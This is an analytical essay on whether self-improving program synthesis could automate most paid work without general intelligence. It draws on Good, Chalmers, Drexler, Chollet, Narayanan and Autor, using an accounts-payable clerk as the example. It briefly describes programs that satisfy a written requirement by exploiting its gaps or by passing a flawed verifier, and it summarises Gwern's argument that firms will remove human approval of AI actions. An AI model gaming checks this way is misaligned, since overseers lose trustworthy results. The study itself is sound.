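# Whether self-improving program synthesis could automate most labour without general intelligence

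## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In program synthesis, a person states a requirement and a computer system automatically looks for a program that meets it. The requirement may be a logical formula, a few examples, a set of tests or a paragraph of English. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1950s, and language models have recently made program synthesis an everyday commercial product.

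The claim examined here is that a system that writes programs, and improves its own code as it does so, could take over most paid work one task at a time without being generally intelligent. General intelligence here means the ability of one system to learn and do new kinds of task about as well as people. The program writer (the system that does the synthesis, whatever its method) would produce a very large number of task programs, each of which does only one kind of work. Eventually, these programs would together cover more than half of what employers pay people to do.

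The claim matters for forecasting because people often expect mass automation to follow general intelligence. If the claim holds, mass automation could arrive years before a generally intelligent system, or even if nobody ever builds one. Forecasters would then learn less from tests of broad reasoning than from measures such as the cost of producing one more working task program, or the share of work that can be reliably checked. If the claim is false, general intelligence would still come first, and impressive coding results would be weak evidence about any job other than programming. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a closely related model, in which automated research keeps adding AI services without needing a single general agent.

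### A clerk and a program writer

Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer employs an accounts-payable clerk to make sure it pays its suppliers the right amounts. She matches invoices to purchase orders and chases suppliers for missing or corrected paperwork. She settles disputes, such as when a supplier bills for 100 valves but the warehouse counted 96. She also watches for fraud, such as an invoice that lists a new bank account for a familiar supplier.

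Matching seems the easiest part to automate. The firm would need a specification, which states what a program must do. An example is "Approve the invoice if supplier, item and quantity agree with the order and the price is within 1%; otherwise send it to the clerk". This leaves out part deliveries, credit notes and foreign currencies, although it sounds complete.

The firm could instead specify what it wants by example, but examples are ambiguous. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in *Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field, illustrate this with FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that writes small text-editing programs from examples. A user who wants to rewrite a column of names types one pair, "John Smith" and "Smith, J." Millions of programs may fit that pair, including one that prints "Smith, J." for every input, and most of them do not do what the user had in mind. The user therefore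 adds examples until the wrong programs are ruled out.

A verifier determines whether an output is acceptable. For matching, the firm could run last year's invoices through the program and compare its decisions with the clerk's. Other verifiers include proof checkers, simulators and human judges. A verifier can have errors that the specification doesn't. Last year's decisions include the clerk's mistakes, so a program could reproduce all of them and still pass the check. It could also pass and then mishandle a kind of invoice that never came up last year.

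The most capable systems for writing programs now contain a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are one example. Given a scanned invoice in a layout that no programmer anticipated, such a model can usually pick out the total and the order number. By itself, the model retains nothing between calls, so engineers surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. In the clerk's office, the scaffold might fetch each new email, pass the attachment to the model, look up the order number in the ledger and log the result. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent the model and scaffold together as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools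 and control logic.

A coding agent is a foundation model in a scaffold whose tools let it read files and edit and run code. Given the matching job, it would draft a program, run it on last year's invoices, look through the 40 cases where the program's results differ from the clerk's, and keep editing and rerunning the program until no differences remain or the budget runs out.

That cycle is not yet self-improvement. When the agent fixes the matching program, the matching program gets better and the agent stays as it was, no quicker at the next job. In a self-improvement loop a system changes its own code or training, tests the result and keeps what scores better. The coding agent might edit its scaffold so that every invoice it gets wrong becomes a permanent test, try the edited version of itself on fifty old programming jobs, and keep the edit only if it now finishes more of them. In slightly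 simplified notation, Ren and colleagues define the step as

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; Eₜ)

Here Eₜ is the signal (scores, critiques, proposed edits) that the system produces by running itself on a set of tasks, and U is the rule that turns this signal into a lasting change. Notes that the agent keeps in working memory only until the job ends do not count. U can change θ by retraining the model, which is slow and expensive but produces stable gains that can serve many tasks. It can also change Σ by editing the scaffold, which is faster and easier to undo.

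### Where the two halves come from

The part of the claim about writing programs automatically is nearly as old as computing, though the goal has changed. In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant assemblers and compilers (Rich and Waters, 1992, *Approaches to Automatic Programming*), and the user still had to spell out the computation.

*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) traces a more ambitious version, now called deductive synthesis, to work from 1969 by Green and by Waldinger and Lee. The user states in logic how the output must relate to the input. A theorem prover then constructs a proof that a suitable output exists for every input, and the system extracts the program from the proof. The program is correct by construction with respect to the user's specification. But Gulwani and colleagues note that a complete formal specification was often as complicated as the program itself.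 *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) calls this the "specification bottleneck", but credits the older methods with producing provably correct code for some intricate algorithms, including Strassen's method for multiplying matrices.

Much of the later research tried to ask less of the user. Researchers let people give input-output examples or a partial program with holes for the system to fill, and now a request in plain English. Examples and English are much easier to write than logic, but they specify less about what the program should do. The system therefore relies more on the verifier, and for a great deal of office work nobody has built one.

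Machines that alter their own instructions date from the same early period. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) describes a technique of Friedberg's in which the machine changed its instructions at random and the results guided the changes. It concludes that the technique was far from a feasible way to program a computer.

The other half of the claim, that such changes might build on one another, comes mainly from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a good enough machine is set to designing a better one, "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". His famous statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that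 because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. He defines AI+ as a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as a system as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The conclusion is that there will be AI++. Good's reasoning supports the second premise. Chalmers points out that the argument also assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, which someone might deny.

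The claim about program synthesis keeps Good's loop but not his starting point, a machine that is by definition better than people at everything, including machine design. A program writer is good only at writing programs. Because it is itself made of programs, the loop may still work, but two steps that Good could take by definition now need evidence. First, skill at writing programs in general has to make the system better at improving itself. Second, the improvement has to help with work other than programming, such as persuading a supplier to reissue an invoice. However, the claim requires a much smaller result than Good's, with no explosion or superintelligence. A loop that made task programs ten times cheaper and then ran out of improvements might be enough.

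Good came close to the claim twice in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected unemployment from "low-grade robots" designed by much cleverer machines, which is roughly the division of labour between task programs and the system that writes them. But his designer was at the level of "the baby Newton and better". He also allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, and that people might have to settle for machines with "only a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory. He thought these would almost certainly still transform scientific research and trading. Neither passage describes a machine of modest intelligence that improves itself, as the claim requires.

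His record on details was mixed. He thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible. That looks like a good guess now that the same language models do both. He dated the whole development to 1978, and Chalmers reports that by 1965 he had moved the date to 2000.

### Six conditions

For program synthesis to end in the automation of most labour, six things have to be true.

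1. People can specify the work, and a verifier can check it. Invoice matching passes easily. A settled dispute is harder, because the best outcome might be the lowest payment or might be a supplier who still delivers on time next month.
2. A program writer can find the program, on a budget that somebody will pay. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Gulwani and colleagues reported in 2017 that a leading technique for shortening programs could explore a space of about 10⁷⁹ candidates, while finding an expert's version of MD5, a common routine for fingerprinting files, would have meant exploring 10⁵⁹⁴³. Language models propose likely programs and so avoid most of that space, but they can still miss.
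3. Self-improvement keeps making the program writer better or cheaper. If the gains dwindle after a few rounds, human engineers are back to doing the improving.
4. The gains reach work outside coding. Researchers call a gain on tasks that a system did not train on, and that nobody used to select it, transfer. A program writer that has doubled its score at fixing software bugs may be no better at producing a fraud detector, where the hard part is knowing what forgers do.
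5. Covering rare tasks pays. Once a year, say, a customs agent bills the clerk's firm for import duty in the wrong currency. Somebody would have to notice that this is a task, specify it, test a program for it and keep that program working. If all this costs more than twenty minutes of the clerk's time each year, she keeps the task.
6. The work left over comes to less than half of all labour. The remainder includes whatever fell out at the earlier steps, along with any new work that the programs create, such as looking after them.

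If one condition fails, a weaker version of the claim usually still holds. If no one can devise a reliable check for disputes, the firm can still automate matching and chasing, and perhaps keep one clerk where it had three. If self-improvement stalls, program writers improve only as fast as their engineers can manage, which delays automation but doesn't limit how far it can go. If the gains stay inside coding, software becomes very cheap and the rest of the economy changes more slowly. The word "most" depends directly on the last condition, so if 60% of labour is left over, the claim as worded is false. Automating the other 40% would still be an enormous change, and a forecaster who had dismissed the whole idea as refuted would have missed it.

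The six conditions tend to hold or fail together. Cheaper program writing makes more of the rare tasks worth covering, and a shortage of checkable work deprives the self-improvement loop of the scores it needs. If each condition had an 80% chance, treating them as independent would put the whole claim at about 26%, but the joint chance would probably be higher because of these links.

None of the six mentions general intelligence, and this is probably where the claim is least clear. A program writer that met all of them could produce a working program for most of what people do for a living. A critic could fairly call that system generally intelligent, with an unusual way of delivering its work. Foundation models make this objection harder to dismiss, since the matching program may itself call on one to read the scans, and the same model can also draft a contract or explain a joke. A defender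 can answer that the system only needs somebody to supply a specification and a verifier for each part of the clerk's job, whereas a new hire would have to learn the job from a few weeks at the next desk. The strength of that answer depends on what general intelligence means and on how much of the clerk's understanding of her job went into the specifications.

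## What counts as most labour and as general intelligence

"Most labour" can mean most tasks, hours, pay or jobs, and a set of programs can cover most tasks without replacing any job. "General intelligence" has at least three definitions in current use, and under one of them, the claim that self-improving program synthesis could automate most labour without general intelligence contradicts itself.

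### Tasks, hours, pay and jobs

Suppose there are 100 jobs of ten tasks each, and every task takes the same time and earns the same pay. If programs take over six tasks in every job, they do 60% of the work, whether it is measured in tasks, hours or pay. But they replace no whole jobs, because each person still has four tasks left. If the programs instead take over all ten tasks in sixty of the jobs and none in the other forty, they still do 60% of the work by those three measures, but they also replace 60% of the jobs.

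The measures move further apart once tasks differ in length or pay:

| What the programs take over | Tasks | Hours | Pay | Whole jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of ten tasks in every job | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| All ten tasks in sixty jobs | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One task in every job, which fills 55% of the day | 10% | 55% | 55% | 0% |
| Six of ten tasks in ninety jobs that pay $20 an hour, none in ten jobs that pay $120 | 54% | 54% | 36% | 0% |

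A forecaster who chooses the measure could report that programs had automated most labour in all four cases, or deny it in three of them.

The share of tasks automated is the easiest figure to distort, because it depends on how finely the list divides the work. If an accounts-payable clerk has ten tasks and a program does one of them, invoice matching, it does 10% of her tasks. If the list instead splits matching into checks of supplier, item, quantity, price and tax, the same program does five of fourteen tasks, or 36%.

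Counting whole jobs has a different problem, because employers decide how to bundle tasks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. A program that did all the coding would leave every engineer employed, each with two thirds of the old job. Job counts also depend on demand. Narayanan points out that translators' employment has stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, partly because there is no obvious limit to how much people might want translated. Someone who measured automation by counting jobs would therefore conclude that translation had barely been automated.

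The wage-bill share, meaning the part of all pay that goes to a given set of tasks, avoids both problems. Let hᵢ be the hours that people spend on task i in some base year, wᵢ their hourly pay, and aᵢ the fraction of the task that programs can do to an acceptable standard for less than the people cost. Then the automatable share is

S = Σ aᵢwᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢhᵢ

Splitting a task in two leaves S unchanged, because the task's hours are divided between the two parts. The base year has to come before the automation. If it came after, and programs had taken over 60% of the work and firms had stopped paying people for it, the other 40% would make up the entire wage bill and the programs' share of it would be zero.

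S will tend to overstate the value of easy tasks. The clerk's firm pays her the same for an hour of matching as for an hour in which she catches a forged invoice, though catching forgeries is probably a large part of why it employs her rather than someone cheaper.

The new work that the programs create, such as specifying and repairing them, must be subtracted from this total. If this work costs N, as a fraction of the base-year wage bill, then "most labour" should mean S − N > ½. With S at 60% and N at 15%, the net reduction in labour is only 45%, and the claim fails. N should include only the work that the programs need. If it included every new job that people find afterwards, tractors would not count as having automated farm work, since the farmhands' grandchildren work in offices.

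### Three definitions of general intelligence

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the claim that program synthesis could automate most labour without general intelligence nearly contradicts itself. A collection of task programs that did most paid work well would be AGI, however simple each program was, because the Charter sets no condition on how the systems work internally. The claim could still hold on a technicality, since a program that is slightly worse than a clerk but costs a tenth as much will replace her without outperforming her. But a forecaster who wants to know whether mass automation will come before general intelligence needs a definition that allows either to come first.

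A second group of definitions requires human-like ability across a range of mental faculties, such as perception, memory, planning and creativity. Under these definitions, the claim that most labour could be automated without general intelligence is coherent, because a system could do a great deal of paid work while lacking some of these faculties. Invoice matching, for example, needs little creativity. Narayanan gives creativity as an example of a faculty that AI developers will find hard to reproduce. His explanation, which he presents as a set of hypotheses, is that AI improves fastest where somebody can check the output, and nobody has a clear test for creativity. It is hard to decide when a system meets these definitions, because machines tend to be far better than people at some faculties and far worse at others, and there is no agreed way to combine these differences into an overall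 measure.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a third kind of definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Developers can buy skill. With enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, they can make a system excellent at almost any one task without making it any better at learning the next one. Leaving out the weights in his formula, he measures intelligence as an average over tasks of

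generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty means, roughly, how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Suppose two programs both match invoices with 99% accuracy. Developers trained the first on 200,000 labelled invoices, while the second read the firm's manual and looked at thirty. They are equally skilled, and on Chollet's measure the second is much more intelligent. He built the ARC puzzles as a test of this kind of learning.

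The claim is clearest under Chollet's definition, where it means that somebody could give machines enough skill, one task at a time, to cover most of the wage bill before anybody builds an efficient learner. In the claim itself, general intelligence combines a human-like range of abilities with Chollet's emphasis on learning.

### Drexler's services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, published the same year as Chollet's paper, gives the fullest argument that broad automation does not need a general agent. It also separates learning from competence, observing that people call a child intelligent for how well she learns and an expert intelligent for what he can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems and people would still call him intelligent. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely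 separate them by training a system, freezing it and releasing a version that works without learning anything more.

Drexler calls his model "Comprehensive AI Services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Translation is one, and so is route planning inside a self-driving car. He then argues in three steps that AI development will come to run on such services:

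1. Advances in AI allow people to automate all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI allow people to automate all of AI research, bit by bit.

These steps do not require an agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and laying out chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. The resulting products can also be separate from the machinery that builds them. A translation system does not need to include that machinery, which can use far more data and computing power than any single product could. The machinery can also pool experience, for example by learning from the millions of miles that a fleet of cars drives in a day and then sending every car the same upgrade.

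The important service is the one that develops new services. Drexler divides it into interpreting a request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. For the customs bills in the wrong currency, one service would turn the clerk's complaint into a specification, another would write a program, and a third would run it on old bills. The firm would then have a new task program that handles only those bills. Drexler thinks general intelligence amounts to an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so the development services are general together, and no single one has to be.

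Drexler's argument supports the claim less than it first appears to. Step 1 assumes, "by hypothesis", that AI can eventually automate every human task, which is most of what the claim about labour has to establish. His argument is about what form the automation would take. He defends automation without a general *agent*, but he does not say it would happen without general intelligence, and his report is subtitled *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*.

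He also allowed a service with a narrow job to have broad knowledge. His standard example is a translator that knows more psychology, history and engineering than any person and uses all of it only to translate.

This mattered because within a few years individual foundation models were providing dozens of services. Barnett, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, objected that the 2019 report had left such models out and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, which would affect costs. Drexler conceded much of this in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report. He writes that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, while language models showed that one technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He had argued in 2019 that packing many functions into one system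 hides their complexity without removing it. He now thinks language models undercut that argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed. He still holds that developers get better, cheaper and more reliable results by adapting a general model to a particular job.

His view of where the generality lies has not changed. He writes in the same review that, by any behavioural definition, the ability to develop and coordinate general services "amounts to general intelligence". In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes AI progress as thousands of tools that each remove some friction from research, and says that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", since coordinating tools is one more task. But a few lines later he gives language models the jobs of understanding tasks, proposing solutions, judging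 results and using the other tools. These jobs make the tools work together, and he assigns them to the most general tool available. A set of narrow coordinators might be able to do the same, but the essay gives no example of one.

### Objections from 2019, and what has happened to them

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before anyone built a single superhuman general system. He suggested that a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do. He disagreed with the proposal about whether a collection of services could later stay competitive with a unified agent.

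He had three main reasons to doubt it. First, many tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Second, people use the same few mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once and share them, and more efficient still if the result can take on new tasks without retraining. Third, somebody or something has to combine the services when a new task arrives, and doing that well takes a broad understanding of the world.

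The economist Robin Hanson took Drexler's side. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he recast the dispute as a question of how "lumpy" AI services are, where a lump is a set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently by separate systems. Economists ask the same question about firms when they study whether a firm should make something or buy it. A firm should keep work in-house when the work needs tight coordination with its central decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller suppliers tend to win, which is one reason the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies failed. Hanson thought that people who expect one big unstructured AI are making the same mistake.

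The analogy is incomplete because firms are run by people with general intelligence. When a firm buys its payroll from a supplier, people on both sides notice if the contract fails to cover something, and they call each other about it. The success of specialised firms shows that general minds can specialise and trade, but it is weak evidence that a network of parts can handle a problem that none of them could have noticed.

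Since 2019 the evidence on lumps has mostly favoured the critics. Ngo's second reason is close to the reason developers build foundation models. Rohin Shah, another critic whom Hanson quotes, expected structured services to arrive first because they need less computing power, and a single system to beat them at most tasks later. But Hanson was right that large systems would keep a good deal of internal structure. Current systems are roughly one large lump surrounded by ordinary software, such as the scaffold of a coding agent.

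Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a different proposal, that AI systems should only give advice and leave people to approve and carry out every action. He thinks firms that work this way will lose to competitors that don't. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, for example, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process, so a firm that removes the person has the advantage. He adds that a system that can act will learn better, because it can choose what data to look at and how long to compute. An agent can also always work as an adviser by only answering, so given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should never do worse than an adviser.

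None of this requires generality. A program that trades one kind of bond all day without supervision is an agent in Gwern's sense, though it can do only one job. Drexler's services can include such agents. For labour, Gwern's first argument mainly implies that task programs will approve invoices themselves instead of recommending approval. But the arithmetic also applies to the people who write the specifications. If they account for a tenth of the time needed to get a new task program into use, faster program synthesis can speed up the process by at most ten times, and there will be strong pressure to automate specification writing as well.

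### Whether the program writer is already general

Defenders still need to answer the objection that a system that can write programs to do most paid work would already be a general intelligence. It is not enough to say that the system is general at building programs but not at doing the work itself. A user who sends in a task and gets finished work back cannot tell whether the system did the work or built a program that did, except that building takes longer.

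A compiler can turn any procedure that a computer can carry out into a running program, but nobody thinks it is intelligent, because the user has to solve the whole problem and write the procedure down first. At the other extreme, a new employee told to "handle the supplier invoices" has to work out how to do it. Program synthesis systems fall somewhere in between, depending on how much of the problem people have to solve for them.

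To automate invoice matching, a program writer might need a written rule, a year of past decisions and someone to decide the forty cases where its program disagrees with the clerk. These count as prior knowledge and experience, which are in the denominator of Chollet's formula. If the program writer needs a similar package for each of 20,000 other tasks, it is very good at programming but poor at learning new kinds of work, and the analysts who prepared the packages did much of the learning. If it can instead take a vague request, ask sensible questions, work out what would count as a good result and build its own checks, it is general by any of the three definitions, and Drexler would agree.

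So the objection works against a program writer that needs almost no help, but not against one that needs a lot. The claim depends on whether there is a point between the two where the tasks that make up most of the wage bill are easy enough for people to specify, but the system still can't specify them itself. It's not obvious that there is such a point, because whatever makes tasks easy to specify could well be the same ability that makes a system general.

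General ability can also come in later, when the task program runs. Some task programs, such as an invoice matcher made of ordinary rules, run without a foundation model and give the same answer to the same input each time. Others call a foundation model at each step. A program that handles disputes might send the whole correspondence to a model, ask what to do and then do it. The program is then just a few lines of routing code, and the model does the clerk's job. If the model is generally intelligent, this is automation with general intelligence.

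Many real cases will be mixed, such as a rule-based program that calls a general model only to read scanned invoices. One way to sort them is to replace the general model with a small fixed one, trained only for that step, and see whether the program still meets its standard. It probably would if the step is reading scans, which would make the general model a convenience, but probably not if the step is handling disputes.

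Firms have a commercial reason to prefer programs that run alone. Narayanan argues that, for the time being, an AI agent can be general-purpose, work where mistakes are serious, or run without a person watching, but it can combine only two of the three. He bases this partly on measurements of reliability, which he says rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years while accuracy rose sharply. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a firm can then automate, or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it useless for automation. If he is right, a firm that wants an agent to handle payments unattended has to give up general purpose, and it can do so by using programs built for specific tasks. The restriction might not last, as he says he hopes reliability will keep improving.

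### Four separate dimensions

In the same keynote, Narayanan distinguishes recursive self-improvement, human-like AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and says that none of them implies any of the others. He compares researchers to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need separate names once they get close.

He thinks self-improvement could mean anything from automatic trial and error with small tweaks, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search", to a system that replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects the near-term kind to improve what developers can measure, such as speed and efficiency. He thinks AI could transform the economy without further improvement in models. The obstacles are reliability, connecting models to existing systems, regulation, and professionals' unwritten knowledge,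 which models lack. He expects firms and governments to overcome these obstacles over a couple of decades, much as factory owners took forty years to reorganise their buildings around electric power. Superintelligence would face limits outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that last ten to fifteen years.

In these terms, the claim about program synthesis is that the first dimension leads to the third without requiring the second. Narayanan agrees that AI could transform the economy without becoming human-like. But he denies that a self-improving system in a laboratory would bring this about, because a better program writer does nothing about regulation and little about unwritten knowledge.

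Even if one dimension does not imply another, they could still affect each other strongly in practice. One obstacle he lists is unwritten knowledge, which a new clerk picks up by sitting in the office and asking questions. A system with the same ability would remove that obstacle much faster than decades of gradual adaptation. So human-like AI could be unnecessary for economic transformation and still be the quickest route to it. He also bases his timescale largely on earlier technologies, and he grants that a future break with the past, perhaps caused by self-improvement, could make those precedents a poor guide.

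### A test for "without general intelligence"

A usable test of general intelligence has to measure learning and count the help that people give. It also has to treat the program writer and everything it can call or build on its own as one system. Otherwise, someone could deny that a general system is general by dividing it into parts and pointing out that each part is narrow.

A test for general intelligence can use a random sample of jobs, weighted by their share of the base-year wage bill. The sample excludes any jobs that the developers trained or tuned the system on. It includes only work that a person could do at a computer, so that the system isn't marked down for lacking a body. Like a new employee, the system gets the manuals, access to the software, and a few weeks to watch a colleague and ask questions. Nobody writes it a specification, builds it a verifier or prepares training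 data. The test measures the fraction of jobs in which the system reaches the standard of a person who had the same start. If it does so in most of them, it is generally intelligent for the purposes of the claim. If it reaches that standard only when analysts step in, the testers record the analysts' hours as a measure of how much of the learning people did for it.

The claim is true if S − N exceeds one half while every existing system still fails this test. It is false if some system passes the test before then, even if firms later automate most work with small, simple programs that the system wrote. A result near the middle, say 40% of the jobs, would leave people arguing about the word "general", so reporting the figure and the analysts' hours would be more informative than giving a verdict.

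Two firms could run identical software in the accounts-payable office and still be classified differently because of how the software was produced. In the first firm, three analysts spent four months interviewing the clerk and wrote sixty specifications with tests for each. In the second, the system had access to her mailbox for three weeks, asked her why she had held back certain payments, and worked out the sixty programs and their tests itself. If the second system could do the same in most other offices, it would pass the test for general intelligence, and only the first firm's software would be an example of automation without it.

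## Turning a job into something a program can be checked against

When three analysts spend four months writing specifications for one accounts office, their time probably costs the firm far more than the code, because a current coding agent could write sixty small programs in a few days. So the first question about any piece of work is whether somebody can say what it requires, or at least recognise good work when they see it.

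### Why specifying is often harder than coding

In *Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects* (1988) and again in their 1992 overview, Rich and Waters argued against a popular hope that they call the "cocktail party" version of automatic programming. In this version, a user who knows only the business writes a brief requirement, a system with only programming knowledge turns it into an efficient program, and nobody programs any more.

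Their main objection is that a brief requirement makes sense only to a reader who already knows the business. Suppose a manager at a large company asks for a new accounting system in a few vague sentences. An accounting expert turns these into a detailed requirement that other accountants can judge, a systems analyst rewrites it in programming terms, and a programmer writes the code. Accounting knowledge matters most at the start of this chain and programming knowledge at the end, but nobody who knows only accounting deals directly with somebody who knows only programming. A program-writing system that replaced the whole chain would need accounting knowledge, and one that served every industry would need knowledge of them all. In 1992 they saw no sign that AI was anywhere near this.

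Language models have largely removed that obstacle. A foundation model doesn't need a definition of a credit note, but it lacks local information, such as the fact that this particular firm lets one old supplier bill in advance.

Rich and Waters also argue that no requirement can be complete. A requirement for cash withdrawals might say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and chooses an amount. This leaves out what the screens look like, how the bank protects its list of passwords from its own staff, and what the machine does if the line to the central computer fails halfway through. They compare requirements to contracts, which work only when both sides act in good faith, because there is no practical limit to what a person would have to write down to constrain an adversary. A good programmer fills the gaps with sensible assumptions, but a search that accepts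 any program matching the written requirement can return one that exploits them.

Much of a working program can consist of business knowledge. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, David Barstow examined software at Schlumberger, an oil-services company, in the early 1980s. The programs used instrument readings to estimate what the rock around a well contained, and each ran to between 50 and 200 pages of Fortran. In a typical program, about a quarter of the calculation code implemented the central mathematical model. The rest handled special situations, such as a result in which water filled more than 100% of the space in the rock's pores. Barstow concluded that designing algorithms wasn't the hard part of programming in this field, and probably wasn't in many others.

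One of his examples is a set of seven equations in seven unknowns. A system that knew only mathematics and programming would solve them directly. But two of the equations are rough approximations, so an experienced analyst would analyse the solid rock using the more reliable readings and treat the fluids separately. A program that solved the equations directly would run without errors and satisfy all seven, but give worse answers.

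### Knowledge that people can't state

Barstow's colleagues explained their methods when he asked, but experts often can't explain what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor argues that programmers can computerise only procedures that somebody can state. Computers therefore took over bookkeeping and repetitive production work, and left people the work that needs judgment, common sense or dexterity. Much of that work is either highly paid, like management, or badly paid, like cleaning, which helps to explain why jobs in the middle of the pay scale shrank as a share of employment.

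The builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions, ran into the same problem when they interviewed specialists to get at their knowledge. *Learning Linear Causal Models* describes how "knowledge engineers" questioned or tested experts to find a compact representation of what they knew, as rules or probabilities. The difficulties became known as the "knowledge bottleneck", which the paper traces to Feigenbaum in 1977. Many fields had no expert to interview, and where there was one, the interview could still miss what mattered. An accounts-payable clerk asked how she spotted a forged invoice might say that the bank details were new. She might never mention that the covering email was unusually polite for that supplier, because she doesn't know that she noticed.

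### Checks in place of rules

Developers now collect judgments of good and bad results instead of asking for the rule, and use training or search to find a program that agrees with those judgments. Photographs labelled with names are enough to train a face recogniser, although nobody has written down the rule for recognising faces, which Polanyi said people couldn't state.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, describes this as a second kind of software. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the developer specifies an objective, such as classification accuracy, then uses gradient descent to search for a neural network that scores well on it. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve the score. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* summarises Karpathy's view that hand-written software easily automates what people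 can specify, while AI easily automates what they can verify.

Besides input-output examples, the judgments can be tests or graded outcomes. A test specifies something that must be true of the output, such as "the program never pays the same invoice twice", but not how the program should achieve it. A graded outcome scores the results of the program's actions, such as the late fees that a payment schedule would have incurred over a simulated year. Reinforcement learning can then use these scores to train a model by rewarding actions that lead to higher ones.

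Specifying a program by examples often works now, given enough examples and modern training, although notes from UT Austin on Rich and Waters's 1988 article sum up the approach as "sounds nice, but doesn't work". It also avoids much of Polanyi's problem, since a clerk who can't explain why an invoice looks wrong can still say that it does, and the program writer may need only her verdict. But the approach fails if she can't recognise a good result, or would recognise it only two years later. It also needs past cases to train on, which many offices have never recorded.

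Autor also discussed changing the surroundings until the task becomes simple enough to specify. Warehouse robots work partly because their owners redesigned the warehouse for them. Similarly, the clerk's firm could require suppliers to send electronic invoices in a fixed format with the order number filled in, so that nobody has to specify how to read a crumpled scan.

### What makes a task checkable

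The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means that people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the quality of the solutions, and solutions can be ranked. Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, gives similar conditions but adds that the system must be able to start over after each attempt.

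For ordinary jobs, these conditions come down to speed, cost, objectivity and agreement between the check and the real aim. Speed varies widely. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, but Wei points out that a claim about the benefits of a new diet takes a moment to make and years to test. If a system that writes programs needs 10,000 test results, it could get them overnight for sudoku, but getting them for diets would take impractically long.

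The time spent checking matters most when a person has to do it. If checking each output takes a fraction c of the time that doing the work would have taken, automation can save at most 1 − c of the labour. Wei notes that for some data-processing programs, following somebody else's code takes as long as writing your own, so c is close to 1 and automation saves almost nothing. Sometimes only one person can do the checking. O'Reilly describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have detected. Monperrus argues that human review breaks down once machines produce work much faster than people can read it, because reviewers burn out. A firm can avoid some of this checking by reviewing only one output in fifty, if it can tolerate mistakes in the rest.

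A check is objective to the extent that competent people would agree on the result. Two auditors will agree on whether a column of figures adds up, but may well disagree on whether the firm should have paid a doubtful bill.

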